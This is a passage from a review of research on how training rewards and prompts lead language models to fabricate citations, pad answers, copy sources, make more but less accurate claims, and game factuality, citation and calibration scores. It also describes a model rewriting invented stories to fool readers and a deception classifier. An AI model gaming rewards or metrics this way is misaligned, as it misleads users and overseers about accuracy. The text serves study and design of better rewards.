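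The scoring rule also makes requesting citations look worse than a rate per citation would, because an answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is. If each citation independently had a 40% chance of being fabricated, an answer with two citations would have a 64% chance of counting as fabricated (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for an answer with one. The models averaged 1.48 citations per answer when the prompt requested citations and 0.97 when it requested a long answer.

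Results by type of question show how much the prompt can matter. These are raw rates for all twelve models together.

| Source needed | Question alone | Citations requested | Doubt permitted | Long answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Obscure | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Nonexistent | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

Asking for citations increased fabrication most on questions about well-known sources, possibly because models remembered the one famous work and invented another to reach the required two. Telling models they could admit doubt greatly reduced fabrication, even when no correct source existed. It also reduced the share of answers with citations from 67.7% to 31.9%, so some real citations were probably lost too.

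Naboulsi later added three models and repeated the analysis on all fifteen. Asking for citations again raised fabrication in post-trained models, from 35.2% to 74.9%. It also raised the raw fabrication rate of one of the new models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, from 47.8% to 71.7%. The other three base models still fabricated less when asked for citations, and Naboulsi does not know why the Qwen model differed.

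The larger analysis also tested how much of the effect came from citing more. The request increased the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced that ratio to 2.28. This suggests that quantity accounts for a large part of the effect, though the adjustment can't isolate that part exactly because the request itself changes the number of citations.

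### Fabrication rises with training because citing does

On questions about obscure sources, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. Most of the rise had happened by the end of the supervised stage, in which the models learned from example answers. The table covers all questions and prompts. Each cell gives the share of answers with a fabricated citation, then the share with any citation.

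| Family | Base | After examples | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3% / 5.3% | 34.1% / 54.9% | 49.4% / 76.1% | 48.9% / 76.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4% / 21.3% | 35.6% / 61.5% | 51.1% / 79.8% | 52.8% / 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0% / 18.7% | 28.5% / 66.6% | 40.7% / 84.1% | 40.7% / 84.2% |

Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of citing answers that contained a fabrication. This share hardly changed between the base and final versions of OLMo 2 (62% and 64%), and it was 48% in both versions of the larger Tülu model. Only the smaller Tülu model showed a clear increase, from 44% to 66%. In two of the three cases, training mainly made the models cite more often, and fabrications rose in proportion. This comparison is rough because the base models may have cited sources on a different mix of questions than the final models did.

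With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication rose 1.09 times as fast on obscure sources as on well-known ones (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is not a clear difference. Before running any model, Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on obscure sources, because a real source exists but the model is unlikely to recall it and so should be especially likely to invent a believable one.

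The first analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen models, the chance was 83% and the ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.86 to 1.01). This result is fairly good evidence against the prediction.

### What a judge that counts citations would choose

Naboulsi also tested whether a judge that doesn't check citations would favor the models that fabricate more. The judge was a simple preference model that used only the number of citations in an answer, their format, and how plausible the cited authors and publications looked, with no information on whether they existed. When it compared answers from OLMo 2's base and final versions to the same questions, it favored the final version in 86% of pairs.

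In pairs with equal numbers of citations, this fell to 51.6%. Naboulsi concludes that the preference was for more citations and that believable details added almost nothing. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less secure. Of the 904 equal pairs, 856 were ties, each counted as half a win. In the other 48, the preference model chose the final version 38 times. Believable details may therefore matter when they differ, though they seldom differed in this test.

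The preference model learned from Tülu's answers rather than from people's votes, so the experiment shows that a judge relying on these features would reward the models that fabricate more, but it doesn't show that real reward models do so. In the voting studies, people's response to additional citations depended on who was judging and what else differed between the answers.

### Three explanations for invented citations

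According to the reward-hacking explanation, training rewards answers that look well sourced, and a judge who doesn't check can't tell invented sources from real ones. The effect of the request and the preference model's choices both fit this explanation. The failed prediction about obscure sources counts against it, and so does the timing, because in supervised training the model learns to imitate examples and has no reward to hack. Reward hacking could explain that stage only indirectly, if someone had chosen the examples because they looked well sourced.

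Instruction following is a simpler explanation. Post-training teaches models to do what a prompt asks, and a model that must supply two citations but remembers none can comply only by inventing them. This explains why the request affected most base models differently from post-trained ones. The prompt asking for a long answer does not rule out this explanation, because it tested the effect of length rather than instruction following.

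Lack of knowledge must also contribute, since a model can't cite from memory a case it has never learned. But this doesn't explain why the same model, with the same knowledge, invents more citations when the prompt changes, or why models invent a source instead of saying they don't know one.

Naboulsi points out that separating these explanations requires changing the reward during training. For example, a researcher could take three copies of a model that has finished supervised training and reward one for every citation, another only for citations that a database confirms, and the third for following instructions unrelated to sources. If rewarding the appearance of sources causes fabrication, the first copy should fabricate more citations than the others. If obedience causes it, the third should also fabricate more when someone asks for citations. If lack of knowledge is the main limit,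 the second should improve mostly by citing less, not by recalling more real sources.

### How research agents earn rewards for citations

Developers reward citations when they train research agents, which can search before answering. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) traces the practice to WebGPT, an early OpenAI system whose reward was based on people's preferences between answers with citations. Newer rewards are based on more direct checks of the citations.

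Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to write long research answers. Most of its reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria that one language model writes for each question and another uses to score the answers. During the first part of training, it also earned a citation reward between 0 and 1:

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of valid citations.

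A citation is valid if it refers to a passage that the agent's searches returned. The claim score is the F1 score of a claim's recall and precision. An LLM judge sets recall to 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't support it. It sets precision to 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if not. An uncited claim has a precision of 1, and its recall is 0 if it needs a source and 1 if it doesn't.

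The judge reads all the passages cited for a claim together, so it can miss an irrelevant passage when another one supports the claim. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) avoids this by testing each citation separately, as the 2023 audit of search engines did, and penalizing any that fails.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, kept DR Tulu's claim score but replaced the share of valid citations with

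v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n).

Here v is the share of citations that are valid, m is the share of cited claims that are long enough to be meaningful, and d depends on how the citations are spread through the answer. The last term, n, directly rewards a citation count. It is the number of different valid sources divided by six, capped at 1.

Suppose an agent writes four factual claims about the Orrvik bridge. Three each cite one supporting source, and the fourth needs a citation but has none. The average claim score is 3/4, so the answer earns 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85 under DR Tulu's formula. The table shows how different kinds of padding would change the citation reward if the judge made no mistakes. For DeepRubric, d stays at 0.5 throughout.

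| Change to the answer | DR Tulu | DeepRubric |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Cite a passage that no search returned for the fourth claim | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Cite an irrelevant passage from the search for the fourth claim | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Add an irrelevant passage from the search beside each good one | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Add four filler sentences that need no source | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Add four cited fragments, such as "1931" | 0.93 | 0.67 |
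| Copy all four claims from passages that the answer cites | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Both formulas penalize invented references, a large improvement on counting. Only DeepRubric's penalizes the tiny fragments, because they lower m. But adding irrelevant sources doesn't lower the score under DR Tulu's formula, and it raises the score slightly under DeepRubric's until the answer has six sources. Both formulas reward filler. Copying scores highest, and DeepRubric's instructions to its judge describe full support as a statement and passage that are "almost identical".

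These effects are small relative to the total reward. In DeepRubric, citations make up 20% of the reward and the content rubric makes up half. However, both projects used GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers are otherwise equally good, even a small bonus for padding can determine which ones GRPO reinforces.

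Reinforcement learning improved DR Tulu's citations on a benchmark of scientific questions. Citation precision rose from 65.3% after supervised training to 90.5% after reinforcement learning, and recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. The citation reward may have contributed little to this improvement, though. After 650 training steps, Shao and colleagues continued training two copies of the agent, one with the citation reward and one without it. After another 650 steps, the average benchmark score was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. This comparison doesn't measure what the reward contributed during the first 650 steps.

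A separate format reward, based partly on having at least one citation, reached its maximum early and then provided little further guidance. A high training reward was not a reliable sign of quality either. An agent that skipped supervised training earned the highest reward but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that it had learned to score well with the particular model judging it.

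Some rewards leave less room for padding. In *ATTRICITE* (2026), a model sees a passage from a published paper and must find the work that the author cited there. The model has to choose one paper from its search results, so it can't invent a reference or add extra ones. But the reward counts only the author's choice as correct, even if another paper would support the passage equally well. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds citation-based criteria to a reward for correct final answers, because agents trained only on the final answer can reach it through shortcuts or unsupported steps.

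### Copying as a way to be faithful

Shao and colleagues describe word-for-word copying of retrieved text as a possible form of reward hacking, which their changing rubrics can detect and penalize. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows how extensive copying can become without such a defense. The models answered questions from passages supplied with the prompt and were rewarded for the share of sentences that the passages supported. The reward did not count citations, but it relied on the same kind of support check.

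A copied sentence almost always passes that check. If ρ is the share of copied sentences in an answer, and s_c and s_a are the chances that a copied sentence and one in the model's own words are supported, the expected reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

In a collection with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of sentences in the model's own words were unsupported. At those rates, raising the share of copied sentences (ρ) from 20% to 80% would raise the reward from about 0.90 to 0.96, without making the sentences in the model's own words any more reliable.

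Pham and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, then tried two common defenses, a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behavior and a penalty for copying. A sentence is "empty" in the table if the question alone is enough to support it, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
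|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| With penalty for changing | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

The reward alone produced answers that were almost perfectly supported but averaged only 14 words. A measure of how often they contained the expected information fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. With the penalty for copying, the model copied much less but refused most questions.

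GRPO contributed to the problem because it rewards every sentence according to the answer as a whole. Among the sentences whose probability it would have changed, it would have reinforced copied sentences (72.0%) almost as often as well-supported sentences in the model's own words (75.5%).

Pham and colleagues' alternative credits each sentence separately, and only if it is supported, not copied and not empty. They tested it with four models on five question sets. At the median, the error rate of sentences in the model's own words fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. None of the 20 combinations showed the shortcuts in the table. But the method depends on a fixed definition of copying, and a light paraphrase of a passage could fall just outside it.

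### Citations aimed at machine readers

An LLM judge has an authority bias if it gives an answer extra credit for citing sources, whether or not they support it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the combined effect of the judge's biases, and random error. An invented reference can raise the score through the judge's biases without improving true quality, and training on the scores can then teach a model to invent more references.

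Whether a judge detects an invented reference depends on what it can check. Hou and colleagues' judges could not open the sources and relied on how references looked, so they would probably accept an invented one that was neatly formatted. DR Tulu's formula would detect it, because the reference would match nothing the agent had retrieved.

Website owners can also edit their pages so that AI search engines are more likely to use or cite them. This is called generative engine optimization, and it resembles search engine optimization, which tries to raise a page in ordinary search results. Some edits make a page more useful, such as stating a fact clearly and naming its source, but others only make it look more authoritative, such as attaching an invented reference to a weak claim.

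Checking citation support does not protect readers from the second kind. Suppose a tourist site says that the Orrvik bridge is the oldest of its type and cites a book by Berg that contains no such claim. A search engine that repeats the sentence and cites the site would score perfectly on recall and precision, because the site does contain the claim. To discover the error, the engine would also have to check Berg's book.

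## What happens to specific detail when writers and models aim for it?

Writers and models can easily add specific detail when they aim for it, but the extra detail is weaker evidence of honesty or accuracy. In one experiment, a language model rewrote invented stories so that readers found them as detailed as true ones. In another, a chatbot told to argue with facts made more than twice as many checkable claims, but a smaller share of them were accurate. Added detail has been more reliable when the model could take it from a source. Training a model only for accuracy can make it leave details out, because that is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

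### Rewriting lies to sound true

Names and places are a weak sign of honesty even in texts that nobody has altered. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested what happens when a liar gets help from a language model. They used true stories, in which people described a memorable event from their own lives, and invented ones, written by people who had read a short summary of such an event. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the 262 invented stories to seem truthful, while the 243 true ones stayed as they were.

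Online participants rated either how truthful each story seemed or only how detailed it was. They rated the original true and invented stories about equally truthful (d = −0.07), but rated the true ones slightly more detailed (d = 0.30). Here d is the true stories' average rating minus the invented stories' average, in standard deviations. After GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the invented stories without any advice on how to seem truthful, the gap in detail fell to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant.

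Two programs also judged the stories. A fine-tuned language model classified 78% of the originals correctly, and a bag-of-words model, which uses how often certain words and short phrases occur, classified 64% correctly. The same rewriting lowered the language model's accuracy to 71% but left the bag-of-words model's at 64%.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote each invented story twice, once to fool people and once to fool the bag-of-words program. For the first rewrite, GPT-4o was told that readers would treat detail as a sign of truth. The prompt for the second listed the ten terms that had the most influence on the program's output, including "ago", "recent" and "last", and gave the program's current estimate of how likely the story was to be true.

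| Rewritten to fool | Gap in readers' detail ratings (d) | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.04 | 63% |
| The program | 0.36 | 51% |

Each rewrite reduced its intended judge to chance and had little effect on the other. (The paper's abstract also presents −0.07 and 0.30 as results for matched and unmatched rewrites, but both come from the original stories, as does the 78%.)

The match matters because readers and the program respond to different features. In one rewritten story from the first experiment, a couple's holiday brochures became old, faded ones that they had found in a drawer. A reader may find that detail convincing, but it adds none of the terms the program favors. Adding "a month ago" could change the program's result without making the story more vivid.

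A liar therefore has to know who or what will judge the story. Anyone could guess that detail impresses readers, but few liars would have a list of a program's most important words. Kleinberg and colleagues aimed the second attack only at the simpler program and did not test whether a similar attack would defeat the fine-tuned language model.

They also did not count named entities. The faded brochures add detail to the story but no names, so they would slightly lower its named-entity density. In another version of the first experiment, the model was prompted to add only details that nobody could check. Readers' detail ratings again did not distinguish true stories from invented ones (d = 0.09). Counting only checkable details might have worked better, but the study didn't test that.

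Some of the effect may come from the rewriting itself. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compared a prompt designed to make lies sound truthful with one that only asked for a paraphrase. The targeted prompt succeeded on the first attempt 53.8% of the time, and the paraphrase prompt 35.4%. Rewriting truths to sound deceptive almost never worked with either prompt, possibly because the detector already classifies a language model's ordinary style as truthful.

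### Packing more names into a summary

Summaries allow a more direct test of named-entity density, because a model can add names while keeping the length fixed. *From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) did this with a prompt called "chain of density". GPT-4 wrote a vague summary of a news article, then rewrote it four times at the same length, each time adding one to three entities from the article.

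For each of 100 articles, four people chose their favorite of the five versions. GPT-4 separately rated the summaries from 1 to 5. Density here is the number of different entities divided by the number of tokens.

| Version | Entities | Density | First-choice votes | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 8.9% | 8.3% | 4.34 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 12.9% | 30.8% | 4.62 | 4.92 |
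| 3 | 9.9 | 14.8% | 23.0% | 4.67 | 4.84 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 15.8% | 22.5% | 4.74 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 16.7% | 15.5% | 4.73 | 4.61 |

Adams and colleagues put the preferred density at about 15%, close to the 15.1% of summaries written by people and above the 12.2% that GPT-4 produced with an ordinary prompt. They based this on the median vote, which was for version 3, and noted that 61% of votes went to versions 3 to 5. But random voting would also have put the median at version 3 and 60% of votes at versions 3 to 5. Version 2, with a density of 12.9%, got the most votes.

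The voters disliked the first version, but the prompt had asked GPT-4 to fill it with "overly verbose language and fillers", so they may have disliked the padding more than the lack of names. The four voters were also authors on the paper, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.112).

Coherence fell with every rewrite, most sharply in the last, while informativeness stopped rising after version 4. Added details improved some summaries and worsened others. Adding the opposing team and its scorers improved a summary about a disputed penalty in a football match. A summary about a cyberattack on a French television network got worse after adding the number of homes the network reaches and squeezing the director's statement into an awkward clause.

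The added names did not make the summaries less faithful, at least by GPT-4's ratings of how well the article supported each summary, which stayed between 4.96 and 5.00. The prompt allowed only entities that appeared in the article, so GPT-4 never had to recall or invent one.

*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), a more recent study of how much information readers want, compared two systems for answering research questions. It measured coverage of required points instead of names. On 13 of 17 topics in the first batch, assessors preferred the system that covered fewer required points, and neither length nor readability clearly explained why. The preference reversed in the second batch, but that difference was not statistically significant.

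### Persuading people with more claims

A model that argues from memory has no article to draw accurate details from. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked to a chatbot that tried to change their view on a political issue. GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers counted the checkable claims in the conversations, and the two sets of counts correlated at 0.87.

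The paper calls this count "information density", but it differs from named-entity density. First, a claim doesn't have to name anything. "Rents rise faster than wages, and most tenants cannot save for a deposit" contains two checkable claims and no named entities, while "Ingrid Dahl met Holm in Orrvik" contains one claim and three named entities. Second, the count is a total for the whole conversation, so it will usually be higher for longer conversations.

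The most persuasive of eight prompts told the models to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be persuasive. It also lowered accuracy. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

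A lower share of accurate claims can still mean more true information. If GPT-4o went from 10 claims to 25 at those rates, its accurate claims would double from about 8 to about 16, but its inaccurate ones would more than quadruple, from about 2 to between 9 and 10.

Choosing replies for persuasiveness had a similar but smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. With open-weight models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation, although nobody had rewarded claims directly. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points.

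The errors did not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade more people. The inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims, since a model that has to give 25 facts must go beyond the ones it is most likely to get right.

### Fewer claims, but more per word

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited some chatbots to messages about as long as those of champion debaters, sent at about the same speed. The chatbots' claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Their persuasion fell by 4.2 points, which removed their entire advantage over debaters who had practiced against them.

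The limits reduced the number of claims but increased their density. Unlimited chatbots averaged 294 words per reply over 6.5 turns, or about 1,900 words, with roughly 1.9 claims per 100 words. Limited chatbots averaged 55 words per reply over 6.4 turns, or about 350 words, with roughly 3.4 claims per 100 words. The number of claims per word would therefore have risen while persuasion fell.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These correlations do not prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because they rest on only 13 group averages and the limits also changed length and speed.

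The coaching result fits the claim explanation about as well as it fits no effect. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims per conversation, up from about three, and their persuasion rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the claim count, as the researchers assumed, then the 4.2-point fall when claims dropped from 37 to 12 implies that 54% more claims should add about 1.6 points (4.2 × ln 1.54 ÷ ln(37/12)). The interval for the coaching effect ran from −0.5 to 2.5, which includes both 1.6 and zero.

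People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If people who rate a model's answers are no better at this, they could reward claims whether or not the claims are true.

People may be more cautious when they know why a chatbot is giving them facts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used the same kind of facts-and-evidence prompt, and their chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points. When they showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its persuasive goal, the shift was 6.3 points. A label that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no meaningful difference.

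### Raising a precision score without knowing more

If asking for more claims lowers accuracy, a developer might reward accuracy instead. One common measure is factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a source supports. FActScore, a well-known version from 2023, splits a biography into short claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Other versions check claims against web search results.

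Suppose someone asks a model about the engineer Marta Lind, and its answer makes ten claims, six of them supported. Each of the changes below would raise the answer's precision.

| Change to the answer | Supported claims | Precision | Informative and supported claims about Lind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Add ten trivial claims, such as "Lind was a person" | 16 of 20 | 80% | 6 |
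| Restate one supported claim in ten other ways | 16 of 20 | 80% | 6 |
| Keep only the two safest claims | 2 of 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Add 30 true claims about bridges in general | 36 of 40 | 90% | 6 |
| Give five facts about Lind and five about a swimmer with the same name | 10 of 10 | 100% | 5 |

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that the first two tricks work on FActScore. Mistral 7B's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%. The score rose to 83.0% when the researchers trained the model to write trivial claims, and to 78.0% when they trained it to repeat itself. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2% with trivial claims. It scored only 35.4% with repetition, probably because repetition only helps if the model can first produce a correct fact about the person.

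Their remedy was to filter the claims before checking them, dropping any claim that follows from another one or from a list of statements true of nearly everyone, such as "this person exists". With the filter, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, its trivial ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%, while GPT-2's trivial biographies scored less than 1%. The models had learned these tricks from examples written for the purpose, so the experiment shows that the score can be gamed but doesn't show that ordinary training would teach a model to do it.

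FActScore checks each claim separately, so it does not detect when a paragraph merges two people with the same name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that combines the lives of two men called Dick Hanley, one a swimmer and the other from American football. The paragraph as a whole describes no real person, but it can score 100% because every claim is true of one of the two men.

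Factuality scores for summaries have similar weaknesses. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) found that adding a sentence with no information to a summary often raised its score more than switching to a model that makes fewer errors. Copying random sentences from the source into a faulty summary could raise its score as much as correcting the error, on most of the measures tested. Scores from a language model prompted to judge the summaries were much harder to inflate, though the model sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source.

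### Rewards that combine precision and detail

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent both short answers and irrelevant ones. If an answer makes T claims and a web search supports F of them, then

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

The first part measures precision and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance.

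The relevance term is there because precision and detail together can still reward a useless answer. In an early experiment, someone asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. This answer has high precision and many supported claims but only one fact about Wildes.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

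| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

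Without the relevance term, rewarding detail produced the highest precision and the least popular answers, which the model had padded with true but general statements. With all three terms, a larger weight on detail (λ) again made the answers less popular. The researchers set λ to zero for their main model, so it received no separate reward for detail.

Surprisingly, rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed. The "+ 1" in the formula may explain this. Its stated purpose is to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalizes short answers. One supported claim earns 1/2, while 20 earn 20/21. The effect of the small detail reward is harder to explain, because at λ = 0.01 it adds only about 0.002 when supported claims rise from 30 to 38. Some of the difference between those two rows may be chance variation between training runs.

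Penalizing length is another defense against padding. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that checks answers against a list of facts and takes points off for excessive length or repetition. It is meant to produce concise but informative answers.

### Rewarding the details a question needs

A general reward for detail counts every supported claim equally, even if it doesn't help answer the question. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, instead gave each question a rubric of the points a good answer should cover. For a question about the history of the Orrvik bridge, the required points might be its designer, opening date and cost. An answer with two of the three would get a coverage score of 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. Optional points can raise the score by at most 0.2, and only if the answer covers all the required ones.

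They trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards. An answer counts as fully supported only if it has no unsupported sentence.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Full support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Full support, number of claims and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Full support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
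| Coverage | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |

Rewarding only full support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions asked for. Of these rewards, only the one that combined full support with coverage improved on the original model in both respects. Its coverage scores may be inflated, because the same models wrote the rubrics for training and testing. The model trained with this reward also did better than the original on two other kinds of task, including creative writing.

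Making fewer claims explains part of the gain in support. If every claim is equally and independently likely to be supported, and 21.4% of 16-claim answers are fully supported, then each claim has about a 91% chance of being supported. At that rate, cutting answers to 11.7 claims would raise the share of fully supported answers to about 32%, which accounts for roughly half of the actual gain, without making any claim more reliable. The same calculation predicts that about 3% of 36-claim answers would be fully supported, below the 9.7% that the coverage reward produced. So that model's individual claims may have been no less reliable than before, even though far fewer of its answers were fully supported.

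The reward for the number of claims didn't always prevent short answers. Answers from a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason fell from 19.4 claims to 8.9, almost as low as when only full support was rewarded (8.6). Wang and colleagues gave 1 point for full support and 0.1 × log(1 + F) for detail, where F is the number of supported sentences. Going from 9 supported sentences to 19 therefore adds about 0.07. But if each of the ten new sentences has even a 1% chance of being unsupported, the model has a nearly 10% chance of losing the whole point for full support, so it would score higher on average by leaving them out.

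## What works better than counting words, and how should a proxy be tested?

Measures that compare a text with something outside its wording work better than word counts. Researchers can score a model's stated probability against the right answer, ask what people believe after reading a text, check the sources the text cites, or examine the model's internal activity. Each of these measures can still fail, either because it gives wrong results or because a model learns to score well in an unintended way. Like word counts, they should therefore be tested both on ordinary texts and on texts optimized for the score.

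### Scoring a stated probability

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p, so the rule rewards reporting an honest probability. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about when the Orrvik bridge opened.

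| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Squaring matters because the plain difference between q and the outcome would reward overconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30, so the model would do best by always sounding sure.

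Unlike calibration error, the Brier score also rewards informative probabilities. A model that is right half the time and always assigns 50% has no calibration error but a Brier score of 0.25. If it could separate answers with a 90% chance of being right from those with a 10% chance, and assigned those probabilities, its score would improve to 0.09.

The term p(1 − p) is also zero when an answer is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect Brier score by giving nonsense answers with 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, a small Qwen model trained on the Brier score alone got almost no answers right on any of four question sets.

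The usual remedy is to give one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. If an honest model has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with p. Doubling the penalty changes the expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative below p = 50%, so on hard questions the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. On one set of questions with some of the source material missing, the doubled penalty cut accuracy on the hardest questions from 21.0% to 9.6%, while the single penalty left it at 20.3%. On one set of math problems, the doubled penalty made almost no difference, so the incentive to answer wrongly doesn't always change a model's behavior.

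The same paper connects this reward to exams that penalize guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. For t = 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points. Combining such exams for every value of t, each weighted by 2(1 − t), gives exactly the reward of one point for a right answer minus the Brier score.

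Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward. A version rewarded only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, and its stated percentages were no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50). With the combined reward, the calibration error was 0.03 and the AUROC 0.69, while accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the correctness-only version. On six other question sets, the calibration error was 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.46 with the correctness-only reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts the Brier score from a reward for correctness. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that writing the confidence as text has drawbacks that no change of reward can remove, and trains a separate numerical output instead.

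All of these methods need questions with known answers, and mistakes in the answer key affect what the model learns. If the checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time gets the best score by stating 72% confidence.

### What readers come to believe

Most writing contains no percentages to score, so *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores the reader's forecasts instead. It defines a model as calibrated if someone who reads its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The text can express doubt in any way the reader understands.

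Suppose a paragraph leads a reader to give a 75% chance that Lind designed the Orrvik bridge and a 25% chance that Eide did. Under another proper scoring rule, the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer, so the paragraph scores −0.29 if Lind designed it and −1.39 if Eide did.

Band and colleagues first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on each topic. Another model merged the paragraphs on each topic into one, adding statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. Band and colleagues then trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs. In the second stage, a reader model made forecasts from Llama's paragraphs, and training rewarded the paragraphs that led to good forecasts.

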